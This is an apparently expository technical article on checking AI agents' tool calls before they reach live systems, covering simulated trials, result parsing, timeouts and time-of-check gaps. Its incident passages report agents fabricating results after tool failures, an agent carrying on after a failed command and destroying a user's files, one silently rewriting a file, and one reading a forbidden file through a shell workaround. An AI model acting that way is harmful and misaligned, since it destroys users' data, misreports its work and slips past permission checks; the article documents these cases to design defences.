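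The test of the judge is more informative about a possible gate. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's official evaluator to establish which of GPT-4o's solutions to multi-round tasks had succeeded. When the judge saw results from the real tools, it recognised 96.7% of the successful solutions and 87.5% of the failed ones. With Gecko's simulated results, the figures were 91.3% and 87.5%. The judge therefore rejected more sound solutions with the simulation, but did not accept more faulty ones. One failed solution in eight still passed, and the proportion of faulty requests among all those passed depends on how often the agent errs. BFCLv3 also gives the simulator the initial data that its tools work on, a more favourable condition than most businesses could offer.

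Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of Gecko to see which ones mattered. On the multi-round tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 72% to 70.5% without argument validation and to 68% without the task state. When they replaced the judge with a rule that accepted any attempt containing a tool call, the score fell to 61.5%, close to the 61% it scored without simulation. Putting all the components into one long prompt gave 58%, worse than using no simulation.

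More computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. On a set of airline tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 65% with GATS and 59% when it worked through each task five times and took a majority vote, even though voting used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). GATS is slower and more expensive than a single attempt, however. On BFCL's simplest tasks, allowing three retries raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.25% to 96.5%, but the average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1 to 2.6 US cents. Most of the accuracy gain came from the first retry.

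### Simulating writes and executing reads

Zhang and colleagues say that Gecko can't faithfully replace every tool. It is less suitable where a tool's behaviour depends on specialised knowledge that the description omits, on the exact current state, or on data that change quickly. It can't yet simulate tools whose output isn't text, such as those that download videos. Errors can also build up within a round, because each simulated reply feeds into the next. In multi-round tasks, the real tools run at the end of every round and correct the state.

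An airline's booking system has most of these difficulties, since the simulator can't know which seats are free. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues propose a hybrid mode that runs read-only calls on the real system and simulates only the calls that change something. They tested it on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline whose databases the agent can reach only through tools. About half of these tools only read data. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini completed.

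| Setting | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 73.5% | 57.0% | 65.3% |
| GATS, all tools simulated | 75.2% | 59.5% | 67.4% |
| GATS, only writes simulated | 78.5% | 65.0% | 71.8% |

GATS added about 2 points on average with everything simulated and 6.5 with real reads. The practice alone helps a little, but most of the benefit in this test depended on real data. In the hybrid mode, a booking that the agent has cancelled in simulation is still in the real database, a weakness that Lin and Milani Fard's order avoids.

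Real reads would not automatically expose the shop's faulty request either. The request contains two dates but no list of orders, so a model simulating the order service has to make up the number of cancellations. It may well make up 48, because its input includes the instruction. The gate can avoid this by turning the condition in the write into a read that counts the orders between the two dates in the real database, which returns 4,812. This takes a few milliseconds and no simulation, but it works only if the gate can extract the condition from the request and the service offers a matching query.

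### World models that predict the consequences

While Gecko predicts a tool's reply, a world model predicts how an action will change the situation. Developers of agent safety software use world models to estimate whether an action will cause harm. *DreamGuard* (2026) traces this work from PlaNet, an earlier system for planning over predicted futures, to WebDreamer, which applied the idea to agents on websites, and SafePred, which uses a language model to estimate the risk of an action before the agent takes it. To build a world model, some developers prompt a general language model, while others train one on examples of actions and their results.

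*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes two ways of using the prediction as a check. A single-action gate lets the agent proceed only if the world model predicts success. The alternative is to generate several candidates and execute the one with the best predicted result. For example, one such system writes imaginary test reports for several proposed fixes to a program and chooses the most promising fix before anyone runs the real tests, which take more resources.

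Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, write the gate as two functions:

*r* = W(*x*, *a*, *P*) and *b* = G(*r*)

Here *x* is everything that has happened so far, *a* is the proposed action and *P* is the set of safety rules. The world model W returns *r*, an assessment of whether the action is risky, which rules it would break and why. The gate G turns *r* into *b*, a decision to admit the action or send it back for revision. A revised action goes through both functions again.

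Zhao and colleagues compared this gate with a weaker arrangement, in which the agent could choose whether to consult the world model, and with no world model. They tested four models on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. On the office tasks, the gate raised the score for keeping to safety rules for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. Optional advice raised it for two models and lowered it for the other two. When consultation was optional, the agents consulted the world model in only 25 to 47% of the office tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted it on the household tasks. An operator who wants a simulated check to take place should therefore have the gate run it rather than leave it to the agent.

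The gate was less successful on the household tasks. The share of tasks that an agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but fell for the other three models. The predictions also miss many risks, particularly those several steps ahead.

### Plants, power grids and networks

Engineers were simulating physical systems long before language models existed, and they can often write down the laws a system obeys. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular plant or network that uses data from the real one. Its predictions come from equations and explicit rules, so they don't depend on a language model's guess about what usually happens.

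Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, use a digital twin to check how language models respond to faults in a process plant. Conventional software detects the fault. One language model chooses the operating state the plant should move to, and another proposes commands, such as opening a valve or lowering a target flow. The twin simulates these commands from the plant's current condition with the fault present. Fixed rules check the simulated course of events, including whether the plant stays within its limits, whether it recovers fast enough and whether any valve would have to move faster than it can. If a check fails, the language model receives the reason and tries again. If no proposal passes in time, a separate safety system takes over. A rejected proposal never reaches the plant, so this is a true gate, unlike GATS.

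The researchers tested the design on two simulated plants with two small language models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and ran each fault ten times per model. The first plant mixes liquids from several tanks. GPT-4.1-mini handled all five faults in every run without needing a correction. GPT-4o-mini handled three of them every time, but succeeded in only five of ten runs with a worn pump and six of ten with a faulty sensor. The paper's totals, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, seem to include ten fault-free runs per model. GPT-4o-mini never left out a required pump or valve, but with the worn pump it kept switching on the main pump too, although the plan had ruled that out.

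The second plant is a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. In one scenario, deposits build up and the jacket removes less and less heat, until the reactor overheats even with the cooling valve fully open. The accepted solution was to feed in less material, which produces less heat and less product. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 reactor runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The models differed most when the cooling valve stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections on average and succeeded every time, whereas GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs and never recovered from a rejected proposal.

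These figures measure how often a language model found a proposal that the twin accepted. A run that ended with the fallback counted as a failure even if the plant kept operating, so many of the failures are cases in which the gate worked as intended. The study couldn't measure how often an accepted proposal would have harmed a real plant, because its plant was also a simulation. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a representative twin and that the twin can only test faults modelled in advance. The language models needed two to four seconds per decision, and whole runs averaged between 33 and 52 seconds. Vyas and colleagues regard the response times as acceptable for slow processes but too long for systems that must react within milliseconds.

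*Large Model-Driven Task Generation and Multidimensional Verification for Power Grid Operation* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for electricity grids that resembles a simulation but scores tasks against rules instead. A large model generates candidate operating tasks from current grid data, and a rule engine scores each one on electrical safety, equipment compatibility, network connections and operating rules. If a candidate falls below the threshold on any of the four, the rules that the candidate broke go back to the model, which generates a new one. The rules are stored in separate files, so engineers can change one without retraining the model.

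The engine matches a task against rules that experts wrote beforehand. It doesn't calculate the currents and voltages after the switching operation, as a simulator would, so a task that overloads a distant line could pass if no rule covers that case. The reported results also don't show whether the check makes operation safer. Lai and colleagues measured how accurately the system recognised patterns in grid data (94.35% after 82 rounds of training) and how quickly it responded (8.2 to 8.6 milliseconds, against 8.9 to 9.7 for three other methods). They conclude that the method significantly reduces operational risk, but these figures don't include the number of wrong operations with or without the check.

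Network security clearly shows why a simulator is useful, because the response to an attack can do more damage than the attack. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that investigates suspicious logins and recommends countermeasures, such as cutting a computer off from the network. Before any countermeasure takes effect, the system's Response Sandbox is supposed to try it on a digital twin of the network and look for knock-on failures. For example, if the suspicious computer is the company's only DNS server, which translates names into network addresses, isolating it would cut off almost everyone. The sandbox would attach a report of the predicted impact to the incident, and a person would still have to approve any irreversible step.

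Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe the sandbox but don't test it. They measured how fast the system loads data and raises alerts, and how well it detects attacks. 91% of its alarms were correct, and it found 87% of the attacks in recorded data. They trained it to choose between four kinds of enquiry and a final verdict, so the tests included no countermeasure that a sandbox could have examined. Their breakdown of the response time has no entry for a simulation either, so the reported median of 6.33 seconds from first warning to recommendation excludes the time the sandbox would take.

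## Reading the result: exception markers, failure returns and timeouts

The gate has to turn the output of a no-load run into a decision, whether that output is a returned object, a row count, a few lines of text or nothing at all. It needs three possible decisions, which are pass, fail and "no verdict" for runs that don't provide enough evidence. For example, if the connection to the stand-in breaks halfway, the run provides no evidence for or against the request.

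### The parsing procedure

The procedure below applies seven tests in order and stops at the first problem. `profile` is a set of rules the operator writes for each interface, because services report errors in different ways. `expected` is the scope of the task, which the gate takes from the user's instruction, not the model's request.

```
function read_result(run, profile, expected):

    # 1. Did an answer arrive in time?
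    if run.timed_out:                         return NO_VERDICT

    # 2. Did the transport succeed?
    if run.transport_failed:                  return NO_VERDICT

    # 3. What does the status or exit code mean on this interface?
    signal = profile.read_status(run)         # OK, REFUSED or UNCLEAR
    if signal == REFUSED:                     return FAIL
    if signal == UNCLEAR:                     return NO_VERDICT

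    # 4. Does the body carry an error field?
    signal = profile.read_error_fields(run)   # OK, REFUSED or UNCLEAR
    if signal == REFUSED:                     return FAIL
    if signal == UNCLEAR:                     return NO_VERDICT

    # 5. Is the answer complete and well-formed?
    if not profile.is_complete(run.body):     return NO_VERDICT

    # 6. Does it satisfy the business rules?
    if not profile.rules_hold(run.body):      return FAIL

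    # 7. Does the effect summary match the task?
    if run.effects is missing:                return NO_VERDICT
    if run.effects differ from expected:      return FAIL

    return PASS
```

The gate can make the live call only if the verdict is PASS. If a trial ends without a verdict, the gate can repeat the trial or refer the request to a person, but it can't forward the request just because the trial found no problem.

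Programmers often write ordinary software to let a request through when a check can't be completed. Tencent Cloud's sample code for its risk-control service retries after an internal error and returns "pass" if the retries fail. That may suit a shop that would rather accept some fraud than turn away every customer during an outage. A gate built the same way would forward unchecked requests to live systems whenever virtual execution was unavailable.

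Each test relies on the ones before it, since there is little point in applying a business rule to an incomplete answer. The gate checks error fields before completeness because an error response usually lacks the fields of a normal answer. If it checked completeness first, it would record a plain refusal as no verdict and waste time repeating the trial.

### Status codes and exit codes

A web service answers each call with a three-digit HTTP status. Statuses in the 200s mean success, the 400s indicate a problem with the request, and the 500s indicate a problem with the server. A gate can't translate these directly into verdicts. A 503 (service unavailable) from the stand-in isn't evidence against the request, so the gate should give no verdict. The same goes for a 429, which means the sender has made too many calls.

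A 200 status can also accompany an error. Many services use it to mean only that the server processed the message, and report any error in the body. GraphQL, a widely used query language for web services, commonly works this way, and its response can contain an `errors` list alongside some of the requested data. A 202 status can also be misread, because it means only that the server has accepted a job, which may still be unfinished. A gate that treats 202 as success will pass the request before the trial has produced a result.

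Shell commands return an exit code, a number that is 0 for success by convention, but exceptions to this convention are common. The search program grep exits with 1 when it runs correctly but finds no match. With the `-detailed-exitcode` option, Terraform's plan command exits with 2 when planning succeeds and there are changes to make, so a gate that treated every non-zero code as a failure would block every plan that contains changes.

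A pipeline, which feeds the output of one program into the next, normally returns only the last program's exit code. Suppose the online shop had command-line tools for its orders, and the assistant wrote this:

```bash
list_duplicates --week 40 | cancel_orders --dry-run | tee trial.log
```

The last program, tee, only saves a copy of the output. If list_duplicates crashed after 20 orders, cancel_orders would preview those 20, tee would save the preview, and the gate would receive exit code 0. In Bash, a common shell, the setting `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline return a non-zero code if any program in it fails. The setting also causes some false blocks, because a program such as head closes the pipe once it has read the lines it needs, and the program before it may then end with an error code although nothing went wrong.

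Other constructions hide failures too. Two commands joined by a semicolon return only the second one's exit code, and `|| true` at the end of a command turns any failure into a 0. A gate can search for these constructions before the trial and classify the exit code as unclear if it finds one.

Even an accurate marker can be misread. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, describes an agent that received the message "sudo: not found" and concluded that it lacked permission. The message means only that sudo, a program for running commands as administrator, isn't installed. The agent's own log contained evidence against its conclusion. In its second attempt, it ran mkdir without sudo, followed by `&&` and a command with sudo. The shell runs what follows `&&` only if the first command succeeds, so the agent had apparently just created the directory it thought it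 wasn't allowed to create.

A shell returns exit code 127 when it can't find a program, so a profile can distinguish a missing program from a refusal. In a no-load run, this code often indicates a fault in the stand-in, such as a container that lacks a program installed on the live server. In that case, it is better to return no verdict, and the operator should repair the container.

### Error fields, partial success and missing data

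Error fields have no common format. In Tencent Cloud's example response, an `Error` object inside `Response` holds a code and a message. Huawei Cloud's *Abnormal Request Results* uses `error_code` and `error_msg` for its database service, and gives the example of a request to create a database instance under a name that already exists. The two errors should also be interpreted differently. Tencent's code is InternalError, with advice to retry, so it is unclear whether the request was sound. Huawei's is a definite refusal, and repeating the call would produce the same error.

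The profile should name the fields in which the service reports errors. Searching the whole output for the word "error" would cause false blocks if the shop sold a board game called Trial and Error, a customer had written "error in my address" in the order notes, or a log ended with "0 errors". It would also miss failures worded differently, such as "denied" or "Zugriff verweigert" on a German server. For a shell command without error fields, the exit code is a better guide than the wording. Text in standard error, the output channel for diagnostics, doesn't prove a failure, because many programs also write harmless progress messages there.

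A batch request can partly succeed. Amazon's Kinesis accepts many records in one call and returns a normal success status even if it has rejected some of them, with the number of rejected records in a field named `FailedRecordCount`. In the shop, a correct request to cancel 48 orders might produce 45 cancellations and 3 refusals because those 3 orders have shipped. The gate should fail the whole batch and return the three order numbers, so that the assistant can either leave those orders out or ask what to do. On the live system, the assistant would learn of the refusals only after 45 customers had received their refunds.

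An answer can also be incomplete without any error. Services usually split long lists into pages, so a preview that affects 4,812 orders may return the first 100 and a link to the rest. A gate that counts the entries would get 100, so it needs to read the total or fetch every page. Agent software often shortens long output before passing it to the model, so the gate should read the output before it is shortened. A parser will reject a JSON document (the usual structured format for web services) that has been cut off, but a shortened plain-text list may look complete.

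Missing data is especially risky if the language model itself interprets the result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents made up answers in up to 38% of runs when faults returned partial data, but mostly reported the failure after outright denials.

The effect summary is easiest to check if the tool prints it in a fixed format. With `--itemize-changes`, rsync's dry run lists each file with a prefix such as `>f+++++++++`, and in verbose mode it ends with a line about bytes sent. Agent-First CLI points out that this byte count refers to the messages exchanged during the dry run, not to the files that the real run would copy. An agent that used it to estimate the size of a transfer would be wrong by orders of magnitude. With a custom output format, rsync prints each file's operation, name and size on its own line, so a gate can count deletions and add up sizes. The guide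 also advises toolmakers to use the same format for dry runs and real runs, so one parser can read both.

Business rules cover mistakes that a technically correct answer may still contain. The shop might require that no refund exceeds the original payment, that the number of refunds equals the number of cancellations, and that no single request cancels more than 500 orders. These rules don't depend on the user's instruction, so the operator can write them once and apply them to every request.

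### An error code that means yes

Amazon's EC2 shows why the gate needs a profile for each interface. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* lists DryRunOperation as a client error, although EC2 returns it when the permission check succeeds. If the user lacks permission, EC2 returns UnauthorizedOperation, which is also listed as a client error. Amazon's Python library raises an exception in both cases, so a program has to catch an exception to learn that the check succeeded.

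A gate that treats error codes as failures for every service would give wrong results for EC2. EC2 returns an error code even when it permits a dry-run request, so the gate would block every permitted request. It would also pass any response without an error code. EC2 never returns such a response to a working dry run, so it probably means that somebody left out the DryRun parameter and EC2 carried out the real operation.

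| Answer to an EC2 trial | General rule | EC2 profile |
|---|---|---|
| DryRunOperation | Fail | Continue with the next test |
| UnauthorizedOperation | Fail | Fail |
| Ordinary success, no error code | Continue with the next test | Stop and alert the operator: the call was probably live |

Kubernetes, by contrast, returns its usual success status when a dry run succeeds. Names also vary within Amazon. Its service for managing encryption keys returns DryRunOperationException, which a gate that looks for the exact EC2 code would not recognise.

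DryRunOperation doesn't complete the procedure either, because EC2 returns no effect summary. The last test therefore ends in no verdict unless the gate supplies a summary itself. For a request to terminate servers, the gate could read the identifiers in the request, look up the servers' names with a read-only call and compare those names with the instruction.

### Why a timeout is harmless in a trial but not on a live call

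When a live call times out, at least three things may have happened. The request may never have reached the service, the service may still be working on it, or the service may have finished but its reply was lost. The caller can't tell which, because in each case it receives nothing. If the shop's assistant sends a refund, gets no reply and sends it again, the customer may receive the money twice.

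*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes that, after an uncertain result, software around the tool should check whether the intended outcome already exists, for example whether the refund is on record, and retry only if it doesn't. The paper reports better reliability without any change to the language model. The check can be wrong if it comes too early. AWS warns that a change in EC2 may not be visible to the commands that immediately follow it, so a lookup one second after a timeout could miss a change that has gone through. Some services also accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request.

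None of this is necessary in a no-load run. As long as the isolation holds, the request hasn't changed the live resource, whether it got lost, finished or is still running. The gate can repeat the trial or abandon it.

The gate still has to clean up after a timeout, because its time limit ends the waiting but not necessarily the work. If the gate stops waiting for a trial transaction without cancelling it, the database may keep the orders locked. It is therefore better to set a time limit inside the stand-in and a slightly longer one at the gate. In the earlier PostgreSQL example, the database cancels any statement after five seconds and returns an error. With a limit of seven seconds, the gate would receive that error before timing out. The profile should classify the error as unclear, because it shows that the database ran out of time, not that the request was wrong.

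### Choosing the limit and deciding when to retry

A time limit that is too short cuts off valid requests, while one that is too long keeps people waiting when the stand-in hangs. The operator can choose a suitable limit by timing trials of valid requests. As an invented example, suppose the shop has timed 10,000 of these and runs 2,000 trials a day.

| Limit | Share of sound trials that finish in time | Sound trials cut off per day |
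|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds (the median) | 50% | 1,000 |
| 2.4 seconds | 99% | 20 |
| 4.1 seconds | 99.9% | 2 |

The shop might accept two needless timeouts a day and round the limit up to five seconds. The average or median would be a poor basis for the limit, because it describes a typical trial and the limit has to allow for slow ones. The operator also needs enough measurements. Ten of the 10,000 trials took longer than 4.1 seconds, but only about one in a sample of 1,000 would have, and the limit would depend on that single trial. If the gate's old limit cut off every trial at three seconds, the log contains no completed trial longer than that, and the new limit will be too low.

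Different kinds of request need different time limits. A single limit for both looking up one order and recalculating a month's stock would be too long for the lookup or too short for the recalculation.

A retry is worthwhile if the cause may have gone away, as with a timeout, a dropped connection or an overloaded stand-in. After a definite refusal, the same request will usually be refused again, so the gate should send it back to the model for correction. Waiting a little longer before each retry helps, because immediate retries add to the load that may have caused the problem. With three attempts of up to five seconds each and pauses of one and two seconds between them, the shop's gate would stop trying after 18 seconds at most and refer the request to a person.

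Retries also allow a shorter limit. If slow trials occurred purely by chance, the 2.4-second limit would cut off 1% of sound trials on the first attempt and 0.01% on both attempts, or one every five days. The real figure will be higher because the causes often persist. For example, a busy database is likely to still be busy two seconds later.

The assistant's faulty request touches about 100 times as many orders as the correct one, so on a slower database it might time out on every run. Misoperations that cover far more than the user meant are therefore more likely to time out than sound requests are, and a gate that let requests through after repeated timeouts would tend to admit some of the worst ones.

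Operators should also check whether their agent software automatically retries failed calls. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance to reflect on the error. If the gate ran three trials for each call, the original call and its three retries could produce 12 trials from one request. The extra trials would only be a nuisance, but the same plugin could repeat a payment if it were used around the live call.

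### Technical and business anomalies in a Chinese patent

Chinese patent CN120653238B, *Large-model intelligent agent dynamic tool arrangement method, system, medium and equipment* (Gao, 2026), also distinguishes technical errors from broken business rules. It describes an agent that lets managers arrange shifts, check attendance or assess performance by typing a request in ordinary language. A large model helps select a tool and fill in its parameters, and the system then calls the tool and examines the result in two layers.

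1. The technical layer checks the status code, the completeness of the data and its format. Any problem produces what the machine translation calls a "basic abnormal identifier".
2. The business layer checks key figures in the result against preset rules and produces a business anomaly identifier.
3. A rule base combines both kinds of identifier and determines the type and severity of the anomaly.
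4. A report lists the type, the severity and a suggested response, and the system uses it to decide whether to retry.

Suppose an attendance service reports that an employee worked 31 hours on Tuesday. The status is 200, no field is missing, and 31 is a valid number, so the technical layer detects no anomaly. A business-layer rule that a day has 24 hours would catch the error. Separating the layers also helps in deciding what to do next, because a technical anomaly often calls for a retry, while a business anomaly more often means that the request or the data is wrong.

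Gao's system examines the result after the real call, though, so it is not a no-load check, and a retry repeats the call. This is harmless for an attendance lookup. If the call publishes a shift plan or sends a message to employees, the first attempt may already have taken effect. The patent's claims include no step to check for this or to compare the changes with the user's instruction. The system also fills in missing parameters automatically before the call, and a clean result wouldn't show whether they were correct. Both layers could work equally well in a no-load run, where they would correspond to tests 3 to 6 of the procedure above.

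### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, lost files after the agent apparently failed to notice that a command hadn't worked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July and identifies the user as Anuraag Gupta, a product manager. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives the sequence of events according to Gupta's analysis:

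1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new one.
2. The agent recognised that it couldn't rename its own working folder, and ran mkdir to create the new folder.
3. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.
4. It moved the files to the missing folder. The Windows move command treats a missing destination as a new file name, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before.
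5. Only the last file survived.

The extract in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes Gemini's message to Gupta that mkdir "likely failed silently". Mashable, which also covered the loss, had not received a reply from Google by publication, and the reports rely on Gupta's account.

Steps 3 and 4 are less certain than the loss. In a Hacker News discussion copied by the site frontpage, one reader objects that `move` can't move several files to a single file name, and another thinks the folder may have existed after all. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` also prompts before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script. The agent may have run its commands that way, but nobody in the discussion establishes this.

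A gate could have stopped the task without settling the question. If mkdir returned a non-zero exit code in a trial on a copy-on-write file system, test 3 would have stopped the task before any file moved. If it returned 0 without creating a folder, the effect summary would have listed no new folder, and test 7 would have stopped the task. The trial of the move command would have been another chance to catch the problem, since its summary would have shown many files disappearing and at most one appearing. If move had stopped to ask for confirmation, with nobody to answer, the trial would have timed out and ended without a verdict.

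The case also suggests that the gate should report failures to the model explicitly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response envelope, the structured part around the content, signalled the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut the rate roughly tenfold. The gate or the application around it has to add the failure signal, because *Same Error, Different Recovery* surveyed software for running or routing language models and found none that annotates failed tool results.

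A description of the failure may also keep the model from repeating it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites experiments in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of the model repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54. A description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of that effect. The experiments used very small models, so the numbers probably don't carry over to the models businesses use.

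Whatever the model tries next must go through the gate as a new request, because it may do more than the request that failed or was refused. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes two examples in its collection of user reports. In one, Gemini CLI failed to replace a passage in a file and then, without telling the user, rewrote the whole file with incorrect or incomplete content. In the other, the agent OpenCode was not allowed to read a file with its own tool, so it read the file through a shell command and later overwrote it.

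### Parsing the order cancellation

The shop's faulty request can now go through all seven tests. Suppose the gate runs it as a trial transaction on the order database, with the option that returns the order number of each affected order.

| Test | Output of the trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer in time | Answer after 1.3 seconds, limit 5 seconds | Continue |
| 2. Transport | Connection intact | Continue |
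| 3. Status | The database confirms the update | Continue |
| 4. Error fields | None | Continue |
| 5. Completeness | A row count of 4,812 and as many order numbers | Continue |
| 6. Business rules | No order has shipped, and every new status is valid | Continue |
| 7. Effect summary | 4,812 cancellations, 48 expected | Fail |

The first five tests find nothing because the database received a valid command and carried it out in full. The business rules in this example apply to each order separately, and each cancellation would be acceptable on its own, so the only sign of a problem is the number of cancellations. A limit of 500 cancellations per request would have caught it in test 6, and the shop would need such a limit for instructions that don't mention a number.

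The gate rolls the transaction back and returns the verdict to the assistant with both figures, 4,812 and 48. From these, the assistant can find the missing condition and write a new request, which starts again at test 1. This time the gate should also compare the order numbers with the shop's list of duplicates, because 48 wrong orders would produce the right count.

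## From a passed check to the live call

A clean no-load run describes one request at one moment. It supports a live call only if the gate sends the same request with the same permissions, the relevant data haven't changed, and the agent can't reach the live system any other way. Suppose the shop's assistant has corrected its cancellation request. Even if the new trial lists 48 orders, all on the shop's list of duplicates, and the gate returns PASS, the live call can still go wrong.

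### Executing the request that passed

The simplest safeguard is for the gate to store the request that passed and later execute that copy. The assistant then refers to it by number and never sends it again. If the request goes through other programs on the way, such as an approval app, the gate can identify it by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its text that changes if even one character does. The gate should put the request into a standard form before hashing it, because listing the same JSON fields in a different order would otherwise change the hash and cause a false block.

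*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on controlling agents, describes an approval record that contains the hash of the request, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a random number that works only once. The hash covers the targets, the values, the timing and the conditions that must still hold. If any of these changes, the approval lapses and the system must prepare a new request.

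A matching hash shows that a request's wording hasn't changed, but the same wording can select different records later. "Cancel every order marked as a duplicate" has the same hash on Monday and Friday, even though it may cover different orders by then. The gate should therefore replace the condition with the 48 order numbers from the trial and compute the hash from those.

The trial and the live call also need the same permissions. Some databases hide certain rows from some users, so the same update might affect 48 orders when run from the assistant's account and several hundred when run by an administrator who can also see partner shops' orders. If the trial used the assistant's account and the live call used the administrator's, the trial's count would be too low. A trial on a copy of the database needs its own login, but the operator can give that login the same rights as the live one.

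Some agents practise on a stand-in and then write a new request for the live system. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one called Randori. For each task, Randori writes a program in LLMbda, a small language whose interpreter labels every value with its origin. If Randori read an untrusted file, failed and tried again, its next program would also carry the "untrusted" label, and sensitive tools such as the money-transfer tool would reject values from it. Randori avoids this by practising on invented bank data. During practice, tools that would change something do nothing, and the file-reading tool returns a fixed placeholder.

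Once a practice program runs without an error, the model is told to write a final version for the real account, without reusing any names or text from the practice data. Nothing tests this version before it runs. The model also writes a final version after using up its practice attempts, even if the last attempt failed. Practice wouldn't reveal a wrong payment amount, since the payment tool does nothing during practice, and violations of the labelling rules don't raise errors until the live run.

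Like GATS, this kind of practice helps a model write a better request but doesn't act as a gate. Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 36 of 48 runs on a set of banking tasks, and across three models it withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks. That resistance comes mainly from other parts of the design. The model writes the program before untrusted data can influence it, and the live tools check the labels. An operator who wanted a gate could run the final program on a copy of the account first. If that run failed, the gate would have to stop without showing the model the details, which might include an attacker's text.

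### The gap between check and use

Even an identical request can have a different effect if the data have changed since the trial. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. It is an old problem in operating systems, where a program checks that it may open a file and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. In a business, the change usually comes from a colleague doing their job. Here is how it might happen in the shop:

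| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The trial finds 48 duplicates and their 48 originals. The gate notes the version number of all 96 orders. |
| 10:00:05 | The gate sends the effect summary to a manager. |
| 10:06:40 | A customer phones about a double charge. A colleague cancels one of the two orders, which happens to be the original, and its version number rises from 3 to 4. |
| 10:09:15 | The manager approves the request. |
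| 10:09:16 | The gate makes the live call. |

Without another check, the live call cancels the duplicate too, and the customer ends up with no order. The 15-minute expiry doesn't prevent this, because the approval is only one second old and the trial only nine minutes old. Comparing the version numbers of the 48 orders in the request would miss the colleague's change, which was to the other order in the pair. The gate has to compare the version numbers of every record the decision depended on, including records the request won't change.

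If `checked_orders` holds the 96 order numbers and the versions seen in the trial, the order service could make the comparison like this:

```sql
BEGIN;

SELECT o.order_id
FROM   orders o
JOIN   checked_orders c
       ON  c.order_id = o.order_id
       AND c.version  = o.version
FOR UPDATE OF o;
-- 95 rows instead of 96: something has changed

ROLLBACK;
```

The query locks and returns only the orders whose version hasn't changed. If it returns 95 rows, the service stops and the gate starts a new trial. If it returned 96, the service would cancel the duplicates in the same transaction, so nobody could change the orders between the comparison and the cancellation. This works only if every program that changes an order also raises its version number.

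A lock held since 10:00 would also have closed the gap, but it would have blocked the colleague for nine minutes. It is usually better to compare versions after the wait and lock only for the live call.

Many web services offer the same protection through an ETag, a version label that the server sends with a record. The caller sends the label back with its write in the `If-Match` header, and the server rejects the write with a 412 (precondition failed) error if the record has changed. Kubernetes gives each object a `resourceVersion` and rejects an update that contains an outdated one.

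Terraform can protect a whole plan in this way. An operator can save a plan to a file and apply it later, and Terraform then carries out the saved actions instead of working out new ones. Terraform's record of the infrastructure has a serial number that rises whenever the record changes. If the number has risen since the plan was made, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. But if a colleague changes a server by hand on the cloud provider's website, the number stays the same, so Terraform doesn't reject the plan as stale.

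A short validity period is the weakest of these remedies because it only leaves less time for a change and does not detect one. It is still useful where a service offers neither version numbers nor locks.

### What researchers have measured

There is little research on this gap in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only two papers on it.

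Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that require at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. They then tested three defences, mostly with GPT-4o, now an old model:

- Rewriting the user's instruction to discourage "check first, then act" plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
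- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Combining two tools into one, so that the second runs immediately after the first, shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The combined tools are fast because the model no longer interprets the first result before the second call. They suit a fixed rule, such as "pay only if the balance is sufficient", but not a decision that needs the model's judgement.

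*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate websites. Such an agent reads a page and takes several seconds to choose an action, and the page may change in that time. In one test, the user wanted a ticket for no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was choosing its action. All ten agents failed every test in which a price, stock level or similar value changed, and every test with an expiring code or puzzle. Three handled pop-ups and shifting layouts because they chose buttons by their identity in the page's code instead of their position on the screen.

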